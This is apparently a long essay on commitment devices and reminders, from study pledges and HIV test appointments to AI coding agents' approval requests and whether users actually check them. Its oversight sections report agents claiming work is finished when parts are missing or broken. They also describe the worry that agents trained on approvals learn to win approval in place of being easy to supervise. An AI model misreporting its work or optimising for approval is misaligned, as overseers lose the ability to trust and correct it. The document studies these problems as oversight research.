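Brade and colleagues explain the result with the same model of present bias used earlier. A student has to study now for an exam that pays off later. Call the effort of studying c and the value of taking the exam B, after allowing for the chance of failing. Leaving out ordinary discounting, she studies only if βB is at least as large as c, which means that

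β ≥ c / B

In the model, signing the pledge adds a payoff, Z, for taking the exam. Z stands for the satisfaction of keeping to the plan, or for the disappointment that the student avoids by not breaking it. She now studies if

β ≥ c / (B + Z)

Suppose studying lowers Lena's utility by 5 units, the exam is worth 10, and keeping her promise is worth 2.5. She needs a β of at least 0.5 to study without the pledge, but only 0.4 with it. If her β is 0.45, the exam alone feels like 4.5, which isn't worth an effort of 5. The exam and the kept promise together feel like 5.6, so she studies. A classmate with a β of 0.35 wouldn't study in either case.

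A reminder letter leaves the threshold at 0.5. It can help a student who would have studied if she had thought of it, but Lena knows about the exam and has decided that tonight is a bad time to study. In the gym model described earlier, a reminder raises the chance that a task comes to mind, while a pledge raises the chance that it then seems worth doing.

In the model, Lena gets Z later, with the exam, so her present bias shrinks it too. If she felt guilty on the evening she skipped studying, the guilt would count in full and she would need a β of only 0.25. The second letter each semester may have had some of this effect, because pledge students received it with a copy of their signed agreement. That is a guess, but the experiment does have a gap here, since the pledge group got different letters from the other group and no students signed the pledge without getting letters.

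Nobody measured Z directly, either. The university kept a copy of each agreement, so students may have felt that they had made a promise to the university as well as to themselves. Brade and colleagues accept that some may have felt pressure to sign in front of their classmates. Such pressure would explain why everyone signed, while most people turned down the locked accounts in the Philippines. It doesn't undermine the comparison between the groups, because that comparison includes everyone assigned to each group.

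If the model is right, the pledge should help procrastinators most. To identify them, Brade and colleagues looked at when students had applied to the university. Applying early brought no advantage, so late applicants were more likely to be procrastinators. Without letters, 48% of late applicants graduated within five years, compared with 65% of early ones. The pledge raised the figure for late applicants to 66%. Letters alone raised it to 59%, though the increase could be due to chance.

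But the pledge also raised the figure for early applicants by about 13 points, from 65% to 78%, which isn't much less than the 18-point gain for late applicants. In the model, this can happen if studying takes a lot of effort. Someone with no present bias wouldn't make an effort of 11 for an exam worth 10, but she would if keeping a promise added 2.5. She would be studying only because of the promise, so it isn't obvious that the pledge would make her better off.

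The effect didn't fade, although Brade and colleagues had also expected that it might as students forgot the pledge or relaxed after early successes. In each of the seven semesters, the pledge group earned about 1.5 to 3 more credits than the group without letters, though the estimate for any single semester is imprecise. Such a lasting effect is unusual for a measure as cheap as the pledge and letters, which cost less than €3.50 per student each semester.

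### Appointments and money at stake

The Malawian experiment compared a soft commitment with a hard one. Derksen and colleagues recruited from bars and nightclubs in the city of Zomba, where 11 clinics offered free tests, and enrolled 1,232 men at high risk of HIV. Every man got a voucher for a little phone credit, which he could claim by visiting a clinic.

Some of the men could also book a clinic appointment for a date and time of their choice, and a staff member phoned two days beforehand to remind them. Others could stake $1.38 on visiting a clinic. That was half of their payment for joining the study and about half a typical day's income. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

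Among men offered neither an appointment nor the stake, 11% got tested. Offering appointments raised this by 16 percentage points, offering the stake raised it by 8, and offering both raised it by 18. So the stake added almost nothing to the effect of appointments alone, while offering both had roughly double the effect of the stake alone.

About 64% of the men who booked an appointment never got tested, the same share as lost their money in the stake-only group. But missing an appointment carried no penalty, except perhaps some embarrassment.

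The comparison puts the stake at a slight disadvantage because the stake required men only to visit the clinic, not to get tested. In the group offered only the stake, 9% of the men visited without getting tested, compared with about 5% of those offered neither commitment. If we count all visits, including those without a test, the difference between appointments and stakes could be due to chance. A stake tied to the test might have worked better, though it might also have put more men off.

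Before finding out which group they were in, all the men said whether they wanted to stake their money, knowing that the choice might be binding. Among those who wanted to but didn't get the chance, appointments raised testing by nearly 20 percentage points, more than twice the effect among men who hadn't wanted to. Derksen and colleagues conclude that appointments work best for people who know they have a self-control problem. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence for it is fairly weak.

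The obvious reason people keep appointments they could miss without penalty is that someone is expecting them. Derksen and colleagues also suggest that an appointment may have made men feel more welcome, since clinics in Malawi mainly serve women.

### How much did the phone call do?

The phone call may account for much of the appointment's effect. Everyone who booked an appointment was due to get a call, and nobody else got one, so the experiment can't directly separate the effect of the call from that of the appointment. The dates when men came to the clinic offer some clues.

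In the groups without appointments, testing had almost stopped about 15 days after the men joined the study. In the group with appointments, it continued for longer, even among men who came on a different day from the one they had booked. Many of these men had probably forgotten about the test until the clinic called.

Yet 71% of the men in the appointment-only group who got tested after the call came on the exact date they had booked. Derksen and colleagues argue that if the call had merely reminded men to get tested, their visits would have been spread over the following days. The clinics usually had no queue, so the men saved little or no waiting by coming at the booked time.

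This spike shows that the date mattered, but it is weaker evidence that men felt bound by it. The caller told each man when and where to go. Someone who hears that he has an appointment on Thursday will probably go on Thursday if he goes at all, whether or not he would feel bad about missing it. Derksen and colleagues cite a study in which prompting people to plan an HIV test had no effect, so a date alone is probably not enough. But a date and a phone call might be enough, even with nobody waiting at the clinic.

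By one estimate, reminders account for only a third of the effect of appointments. In a trial in Thailand (Salvadori, Adam and colleagues, 2020, *Appointment reminders to increase uptake of HIV retesting by at‐risk individuals*), counsellors encouraged 651 people who had tested negative for HIV to come back for another test within six months. After seven months, 11.2% of those who heard nothing more had come back, compared with 19.3% of those who got a text reminder and 36.7% of those who had booked an appointment and got a reminder about it. The text alone therefore raised the return rate by 8.1 percentage points, about a third of the 25.5-point increase from an appointment with a reminder.

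But the two groups got different reminders. People without an appointment got a text after 24 weeks asking them to phone and book one, which gave them another task to put off. Only 14 of the 218 people in that group phoned to book after getting a text. People with an appointment got a text a week beforehand, followed by a phone call if they didn't reply. The call seems to have mattered, because 17 people confirmed by text and another 59 after the call. Nearly a third of the people sent texts never received them, which must have hurt the group that relied on texts alone.

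Salvadori and colleagues accept that they can't separate these features. Reminders probably contributed more than the estimated third, because the people with appointments got the stronger reminder.

Some of the benefit came from people getting tested sooner than they would have otherwise. After about 18 months, 38% of those who had booked an appointment had come back, compared with 22% of those who had heard nothing more, so their lead had shrunk from 25.5 percentage points to about 16. Getting tested sooner is still useful, since the programme wanted people at risk to test often.

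A trial in Kenya comes closer to isolating the effect of the reminder. In *Effect of Text Message, Phone Call, and In-Person Appointment Reminders*, Mugo, Wahome and colleagues (2016) gave 410 young adults a card with the date of a repeat HIV test. Some also got a text and a phone call, or a reminder in person if they had no phone. Attendance was 41% with only the card and 59% with the reminders.

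Reminding people of an appointment therefore added 18 points in Kenya, while the Thai text without an appointment added 8. The comparison is rough because the patients and the reminders differed, but it fits the earlier argument that an alarm can make a promise more effective.

### Booking time to study

Online courses are a natural place to test commitments to start a task, because many learners enrol but never start the work. The simplest approach is to ask learners when they plan to study. Baker, Evans and Dee tried this in an experiment with 18,043 learners, inviting some of them to schedule a time to watch the lectures. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (Meenakshi, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the invitation didn't make learners any more likely to persist with the course. Brade and colleagues describe its long-term effects as negative.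 Learners could ignore the schedule without penalty.

In a later experiment with a university course that counted towards students' degrees, Baker, Evans and colleagues (2019) found that scheduling lecture watching raised students' early scores (*Does Inducing Students to Schedule Lecture Watching in Online Classes Improve Their Academic Performance?*). Perhaps a schedule helps more when students already have a good reason to finish, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

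Meenakshi and colleagues tested a much stricter scheme in an Indian web-development course with 946 learners. Each day had seven two-hour slots. Learners could enter the course only during a slot they had booked, but they could continue working after it ended. Each learner had 21 bookable hours, and missing a slot used up two of those hours. Anyone who was active for at least 90% of a slot earned another booking for the same day.

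The entry rule is an unusual gate because it withholds the course itself, whereas the screen lock described earlier withholds distractions until work begins. A learner who puts off starting during a booked slot may not get another chance that day. The course organisers imposed the gate, so learners bound themselves only by choosing a time.

Learners showed up for 86.8% of 1,862 bookings, where showing up meant watching more than one minute of video during the slot. They were active for at least half of the slot in 54.9% of bookings. The scheme was therefore much better at getting people to start than at keeping them working, though the figures exclude any work done outside the video player.

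Learners also made 87.5% of their bookings on the day of the slot, and they showed up for 88.8% of these. They showed up for 73.6% of bookings made one day before the slot and 62.5% of those made two days before, though there were only 16 bookings in the last group. Commitments may be easier to keep when they are made closer to the time. But people who book on the day also know more about how that day will go, so they may be better at choosing a time.

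It matters more whether booking made people study more regularly. The scheme began 37 days into the course. Among the 180 learners who used it and were active both before and after it began, the average number of study days rose from 1.01 to 1.33 a week, though the median increase was only 0.17 days a week.

These 180 learners were not a random sample, because they still had work to do when booking began and were willing to book. Another 603 learners were active only before the scheme started and never booked. Many of them had finished the course, but the group would also include anyone who gave up because of the gate, and the average doesn't count the study days those learners lost. The 180 may also have studied more for some other reason, such as the approaching end of the programme.

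Meenakshi and colleagues tried to allow for this by using an earlier course, which had no booking and which most of the same learners had taken. For each learner, they subtracted the change in study days in the old course from the change in the new one over the same weeks. Among learners who made bookings, this gave a gain of 1.37 days a week. But almost everyone had finished the old course by then, so activity there would have fallen anyway, and subtracting a fall makes the gain look larger.

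Across all 810 learners who had taken both courses, the gain was only 0.04 days a week, so the study provides no evidence that the scheme made learners as a whole study more regularly. This doesn't rule out an effect of booking, because most of these learners had finished the new course before the scheme began.

Even if the increase is real, we cannot tell which part of the scheme caused it, because the gate, the limit on hours, the monitoring and the extra bookings all began together. Meenakshi and colleagues suggest that their scheme succeeded and Baker, Evans and Dee's invitation failed because only the scheme was binding, but they accept that only a randomised comparison could settle this. They measured how regularly people studied, not how much they learned.

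### A message or a block

The most direct comparison between a reminder and a hard commitment comes from a nine-week online statistics course run by Stanford University. In *Can Behavioral Tools Improve Online Student Outcomes?*, Patterson (2015) randomly assigned 657 students to different versions of a computer program. One version let students set a daily limit on distracting websites in advance and blocked the sites once they reached it. Another showed an on-screen reminder after they had spent time on such sites. A third offered to block the sites for up to an hour when students opened the course website.

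Students who could set a limit in advance spent about five and a half hours (24%) more on the course than the control group. They were also 11 percentage points more likely to complete it, an increase of 40%, and their grades were 0.29 standard deviations higher. The reminder had no measurable effect. The hour-long block may have helped a little, but its effect could be due to chance. The published version, *Can behavioral tools improve online student outcomes?* (Patterson, 2018), gives the same figures for the advance limit.

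The reminder reached students while they were doing something more enjoyable than statistics. Like Lena, many of them probably hadn't forgotten the work and just didn't feel like doing it.

The weak result for the hour-long block is more surprising, because it also made distracting sites unavailable. Timing may explain the difference. Students could use the block only when they opened the course website, and by then they had already started. Those who most needed help might never have got that far. The daily limit, which students had set in advance, applied wherever they were online.

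Only 18% of the students eligible for Patterson's study completed the survey and installed the program in time, so those in the sample were probably unusually willing. The advance limit also had its largest effect on students whose characteristics predicted they would do well. The limit might do less for students who wouldn't install such a program, or who have another device within reach.

### Which combinations did the experiments test?

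A full comparison would have four groups: one with neither a reminder nor a commitment, one with only a reminder, one with only a commitment, and one with both. None of these experiments had all four groups for the same commitment. The table shows which combinations they tested, with rounded figures.

| Experiment and result | Neither | Reminder only | Commitment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
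| Germany: graduated within five years | 57% | 63% | Not tested | 72% |
| Thailand: came back for an HIV test | 11% | 19% | Not tested | 37% |
| Kenya: came back for an HIV test | Not tested | Not tested | 41% | 59% |
| Malawi: got an HIV test | 11% | Not tested | 19% (stake) | 27% (appointment) |
| Stanford: completed the course | About 28% | No clear change | About 39% | Not tested |

The Stanford experiment and the stake in Malawi show that a hard commitment can work without a reminder. The evidence on soft commitments is less complete. In Germany and Thailand, people with a commitment did better than people with only a reminder, but they also got a different reminder. An appointment also combines several things, including a plan, a promise and a person who is waiting.

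The German study would have gained most from adding a group of students who signed the pledge but got no letters. If 72% of them had also graduated within five years, the letters would have been unnecessary. If the figure had been close to 57%, the pledge would have depended on the letters to remind students of it. The Kenyan trial suggests the figure would probably have been at least somewhat below 72%, since many more people kept an appointment when someone reminded them of it than when they had only the card.

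## Do prompts from AI systems get people to check the system's work?

The clinics in Kenya and Thailand could tell whether a reminder had worked because people either came for a test or didn't. It is harder to tell whether a prompt from an AI system got someone to check its work, because the person can click "approve" without reading anything, and that click looks the same as one made after ten minutes of careful study.

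The problem arises mainly with AI agents, which take actions, such as editing files or sending emails, as well as answering questions. Most of the research concerns coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. Checking, approving or correcting an agent's work is an oversight task, and the agent can prompt the user to do it at different points. It may submit a plan before it starts, stop partway through to request approval for one action, or notify the user when the finished work is ready to check. At the self-driving company Nuro, for example, agents work overnight and leave code for engineers to review in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

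Agents also stop to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work in a sample of 500,000 cases. In 35% of them it was offering the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it was asking for approval or confirmation. Users can answer a request for approval with just a yes, but they have to at least pick an approach when offered a choice.

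### Responding, examining and catching

Suppose an AI agent asks to run the command "python3 setup.py", which starts a script. The user *responds* by clicking a button. She *examines* the request if she opens the script and reads it. She *catches* an error if she notices that one line deletes a folder she needs, and refuses the request. She could also read the script but miss that line.

Approval requests are very good at getting a response because the agent can't carry out the action until the user answers. But the user can approve the action without checking anything.

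An AI system's approval request is very different from a bank's text reminding someone to save. The text usually interrupts nothing important, the saver can satisfy it only by making a deposit, and the bank can see the deposit. An approval request interrupts work the user wants to continue, and approving is the quickest way to get back to it. Afterwards, nothing shows whether the user checked the system's work.

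Like the gym's reminders, an approval request brings a task to mind without making it seem more worth the effort. Suppose reading a command takes Hugo 2 units of effort, one command in 200 is dangerous, and running a dangerous one would be as bad for him as 500 units of effort. If reading always reveals the danger, it prevents 2.5 units of harm on average, which is more than the effort it takes. But the harm would come later, and with a β of 0.7, preventing it feels worth only 1.75 units now, so he clicks "approve" without reading.

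If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, reading a command would save 0.5 on average, and even someone with no present bias would skip it. So an observer can't tell whether a person who approves without reading is giving in to temptation or making a sensible choice.

### When one request is dangerous

Until August 2026, Claude Code's default was to ask before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of plans. It takes the 97% as a sign that many users were approving requests by reflex.

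Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people catch dangerous commands. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

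That fall looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to approval requests as they see more of them. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If testers had stayed as alert as they were early on, they would have caught roughly 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and still missed more than 870. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people, and the fastest clickers may have been the most likely to reach a fiftieth request.

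The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment needed protecting. Developers with their own files at stake might read more carefully. But people who know someone is evaluating them usually try harder. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to ask users for approval less often, so it had an interest in showing that approval requests work badly.

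People did much better in an experiment where supervising was the whole task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The group blocked 59.6% of these overreaches.

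The participants had no other work to get back to, the study took about 11 minutes, and the requests were in plain language. More than a third of the actions should have been refused, at least by Yan's standard, so checking was often useful. Any of these differences could explain the better result. The standard is debatable, since it counts phoning the airport to confirm a flight as an action to refuse, yet 30 of the 34 participants allowed the call and many people would consider it helpful.

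### What does a high approval rate show?

We can learn very little from a 97% approval rate alone. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who checks perfectly will approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. In its earlier study of agents that other companies had built on its models, it found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Users may reject plans more often because they read them more carefully, but also because a plan is more likely to be wrong or not to their taste.

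Experienced users may also supervise differently. Newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approval requests in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it 750 times. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work). Anthropic explains that these users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

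That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also cannot interrupt a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

Many users had stopped most requests from appearing. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run some commands without asking. Often the rule covered any command that starts a program such as Python, which can do almost anything. At some point, 62% had either turned requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for this kind of command, and a quarter of sessions began with requests off. The 97% therefore covers only the remaining requests,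 which presumably came more often from people who still wanted to be asked.

Turning off an agent's requests for approval can lead to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode". Because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often the setting causes harm. The risk may be very small if the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can't reach anything important.

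In 31 cases, some of which overlap with the 80, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A person can read such a request carefully and still be unable to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action at all. For example, emailing a spreadsheet to a client looks harmless even if the agent pasted passwords into it ten steps earlier.

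### What practitioners say

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered survey questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

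The interviews suggest several reasons. One person thought that answering requests defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that they "stopped caring". A third said that if they had three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing, test the result later and ship it if it worked. The first and third sound more like Hugo than like someone who forgot to check.

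People do pay more attention to some requests than others, though. About three-quarters said they looked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Saving attention for risky requests makes sense if people can recognise them at a glance. That seems doubtful, since most of the testers approved a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous. But the testers were a different group, and the practitioners who volunteered for interviews and surveys may have been unusually interested in permissions.

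Checking an agent's finished work doesn't seem to make people more careful about its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem.

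That last result is surprising. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

In the same survey, 69% of respondents agreed that reading code line by line couldn't keep up with the amount agents produce, and 41% had often seen an agent report that it had finished when parts were missing or broken. A notice that work is ready may therefore come too early, and a user who trusts it will miss errors that a check should catch.

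### Overridden warnings in hospitals

Doctors have faced a similar problem for decades. Prescribing software can warn them when two drugs may interact badly, and they can follow or override the warning. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that doctors and other clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings.

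Many of the warnings are irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them can be good practice. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to more than 90% in another. A hospital can't tell from its override rate alone how many of its doctors' overrides are inappropriate.

Research on "alert fatigue" has rarely dealt with this. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that said how it measured fatigue, which was by counting alerts. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose looking instead for a large and lasting fall in *appropriate* responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes.

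By that standard, the 97% approval rate for Claude Code is not evidence of fatigue, because nobody knows how many of the approvals were mistakes. The testers' drop from 17% to 5% is closer to being evidence, because refusing a dangerous command is clearly the right response. But those figures don't come from tracking the same people over time, and they don't show that the decline lasts beyond one session.

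Warnings can be useful even when doctors override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of various prescribing alerts, and 84% of them reported better prescribing. For alerts about drug interactions, however, only five of the ten studies that could isolate the effect found an improvement. Most of the 69 studies were of poor quality.

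Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, reviewed eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly improved what doctors prescribed but had no clear effect on the harmful interactions they were supposed to prevent. The estimate for harm is too imprecise to rule out either a useful reduction or an increase.

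Approval requests may work less well than these warnings. The prescribing software shows a warning only when it has detected a possible problem, whereas a coding agent that asks before every command doesn't show the user which commands need more attention.

### Can overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using an AI agent can make people worse at checking its work. They say the user has two jobs at once, getting the work done and supervising how the agent does it. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and because most of them are fine, the user starts to approve them by habit. The user also gets less practice at the work and gradually loses the skill needed to notice mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same pattern in 1983 as an "irony of automation":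 as a system becomes able to do more, its operator becomes less prepared to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a further problem that is specific to AI. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If they treat each approval as a success, they may reward agents for whatever makes people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Approvals from tired users would then train agents to be even harder to supervise.

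The early steps of this argument fit the surveys and the tester experiment. The evidence for lost skill is more indirect, since it comes largely from research on other kinds of automation and on people who use chatbots for tasks such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training problem as potential and don't show that it has happened.

They consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as people did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to authorise as it goes. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt it more often, which suggests that some adaptation does occur, but practitioners also report carelessness.

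Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs would help, but these would not be enough on their own because people also have to read them. Salerno and colleagues found in the practitioner survey that 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, yet 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's reasoning because they lacked time, were tired or had too much of it to read.

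Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies, including designs that enforce checking and others that make it easier to see whether people are checking. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's work and record how many a reviewer catches, roughly as Anthropic did with its testers. It could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that employees may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better.

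### Choosing to be asked

Users could make some of these decisions in advance. In Yan's experiment, another group of 35 people set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They could tell the assistant to go ahead, to ask each time, or to never take that kind of action. "Never" works as a hard commitment because it removes the option of approving the action later.

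They chose "never" for only 16 of the 140 rules and "ask" for 114. When the assistant then asked about an action that went beyond its instructions, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. Selection probably explains some of that gap, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see requests about it. But even counting everything that "never" stopped, the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overall. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan assigned a later batch of recruits only to the group with rules. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already been careful.

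## How can a system bind its user to an oversight task?

People who tell an AI agent to ask before acting can still approve every request unread, so they have not yet bound themselves to check anything. To bind them, a system would have to make skipping the check harder or penalize it. Suppose Nadia manages customer service for an online shop, where an AI agent answers complaints and issues refunds. The shop's software logs everything the agent does, and Nadia has resolved to review the log every Friday at four.

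The review takes 6 units of effort and saves her 8 units of trouble later, on average. With a β of 0.7, those 8 units feel like 5.6 on the day of the review. So on Monday she wants to do Friday's review, but on Friday the benefit seems 0.4 units too small to justify the effort. On quiet Fridays the review takes only 5 units of effort, and she does it if she remembers.

Here are five ways to hold her to it.

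| Design | What it changes | How she can evade it | Cost if she has a good reason to skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification at four | Her attention | Swipe it away | None |
| Slot she books in her calendar | Her attention, and what else fills the hour | Move it to next week | Almost none |
| Pledge that a colleague can see | The social cost of skipping | Mark the review as done without reading | Explaining herself to the colleague |
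| Agent stops until she opens the log | Her options | Open the log and close it again | Refunds wait, unless she opens the log unread |
| Agent stops until she answers questions about the log | Her options, and the effort of pretending | Look up the answers and skip the rest | Refunds wait until someone passes the test |

### Prompts she can ignore

A notification changes neither the 6 nor the 5.6. It helps on quiet Fridays when Nadia would otherwise have forgotten, but has no effect on ordinary Fridays.

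A better-timed notification might do more. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that asks people what they intend to do on their computer. A language model then checks the screen every two seconds and sends a notification if the person seems to be doing something else. Twenty-two people each spent a week with this assistant, a week with a fixed reminder of their intention, and a week with a program that only recorded their activity, in random order.

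Participants were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the fixed reminder. But a language model judged whether they were off task, using the same method it used to decide when to send notifications, so this measure may overstate the assistant's benefit. Participants' own ratings of how well they kept to their intentions rose by less, from 4.23 to 4.44 out of 5. They also found the assistant more disruptive than either alternative.

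Choi and colleagues deliberately let users dismiss the notifications, so the assistant prompts people without binding them. It might detect that Nadia had drifted from the log to her email, but it would have more trouble detecting that she was thinking about something else while the log was on her screen.

A booked slot helps slightly more than a notification because it keeps meetings out of the hour. If that lowers the effort of reviewing from 6 to 5.5, the review is worth doing even on an ordinary Friday. But Nadia can move the slot in two seconds, and nobody is waiting for her, whereas the clinic was expecting participants in the HIV experiments. The Indian web-development learners described earlier showed up for most of the slots they booked, but they couldn't enter the course at any other time. Nadia can open the log whenever she likes, so any particular Friday is easy to skip.

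If Nadia makes a pledge, her colleague Marcus can see each week whether she has marked the review as done. Suppose that missing it would cause her 1 unit of embarrassment that same evening. Because the embarrassment would be immediate, avoiding it counts in full, so the review now feels worth 6.6 and she does it. Marcus can also tell a good excuse from a bad one, so if Nadia's son is in hospital, she only has to tell Marcus.

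Marcus sees only the mark, though, so Nadia could add it without opening the log. But she would then be lying to him as well as breaking her promise, which many people would find harder than just breaking the promise. A more likely problem is that Marcus stops looking. Once Nadia realises this, the pledge works no better than a notification.

### A gate that opens with one click

Now suppose the agent stops at four on Friday and doesn't restart until Nadia opens the log. Without the agent, she would have to issue the afternoon's refunds herself, which would take 4 units of effort. Opening the log takes 0.1, so she opens it. But the gate doesn't require her to read it. Reading it would take the other 5.9 and still feels worth only 5.6, so she closes the log without finishing the task.

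The best evidence of how people respond to this kind of gate comes from cars. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer and control the car's speed, but the driver still has to watch the road. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used such a system as they drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the study together.

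Autopilot inferred attention from force on the steering wheel. If it detected no force, it showed a message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver still did nothing, it added sounds, and finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The sequence began with a reminder and ended with a hard penalty, but Tesla had imposed both.

The drivers triggered 3,858 alerts in about 12,000 miles, and 98% of these ended at the first stage. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26%, while the rate of alerts that went past that stage fell by 64%. By the fourth week, drivers took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended. In the seconds around first-stage alerts, they spent more time looking away from the road and doing things such as using their phones.

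Drivers using partial automation had learned how little they needed to do. In most cases they nudged the wheel, and sometimes they used a knee. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who thinks that drivers will nudge the wheel if they are trained to treat that as paying attention.

The first-stage alerts got some drivers to put their hands back on the wheel but didn't get them to look at the road more. The share of time with no hands on the wheel fell from 48% just before an alert to 35% just after it. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before an alert, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. The drop during the alert was mostly because drivers looked at the screen showing the message. In about half of the first-stage alerts, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it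 enough for the sensor to detect, which probably made drivers take the alerts less seriously.

Lockouts also fell, from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the slowdown and lockout deter misuse. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them two seconds after a lockout, so some may not have understood the penalty.

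The study also had no group of drivers without reminders. People may pay less attention as they get used to any new car, and they might have paid even less without the alerts. The change in how drivers responded is easier to attribute to the alerts, since those who wanted to avoid a lockout had to learn when the sounds would start.

A second study followed 29 drivers of a Volvo with a similar system, which also required hands on the wheel. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group had an updated version of the reminders, but according to IIHS, its members were still distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system. The researchers had picked that group because its members drove a lot on highways, where the system works best,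 so the result is weak evidence of whether the update helped.

Some AI agents have had a similar gate. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses websites, with a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the page. Activity on a page, like force on a steering wheel, doesn't prove that a person is attentive. Someone could presumably keep the agent going by moving the mouse now and then while watching television.

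Stopping can also do harm. A car that slows down in a live lane may be hit from behind, and some cars make an emergency call when they slow down this way. An agent that stops halfway through a batch of refunds may leave customers with an email about money that never arrives. Nadia's gate would be safer if it let the agent finish what it had started and only blocked new work.

### Testing whether she read it

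Suppose the agent restarts only when Nadia answers three questions, such as which customer got the week's largest refund. Reading the log takes 6 units of effort, but it gives her a benefit that feels like 5.6 and avoids the 4 she would lose if the agent stayed idle, which leaves her 3.6 ahead. Looking up only the answers might take 1 unit and avoid the same loss of 4, which would leave her 3 ahead, so she reads the log.

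This weak test works, even though cheating takes only a sixth of the effort of the review, because the review was only 0.4 short of being worthwhile without it. The test works as long as the easiest way to pass it without reading takes more effort than that shortfall. The simpler gate failed because opening the log took only 0.1.

This works only under limited conditions. If Nadia can paste the log and the questions into a chatbot for 0.3 units of effort, she will do that instead of reading the log. On a busy Friday, when reading would take 9 units, the shortfall is 3.4, so she looks up the answers.

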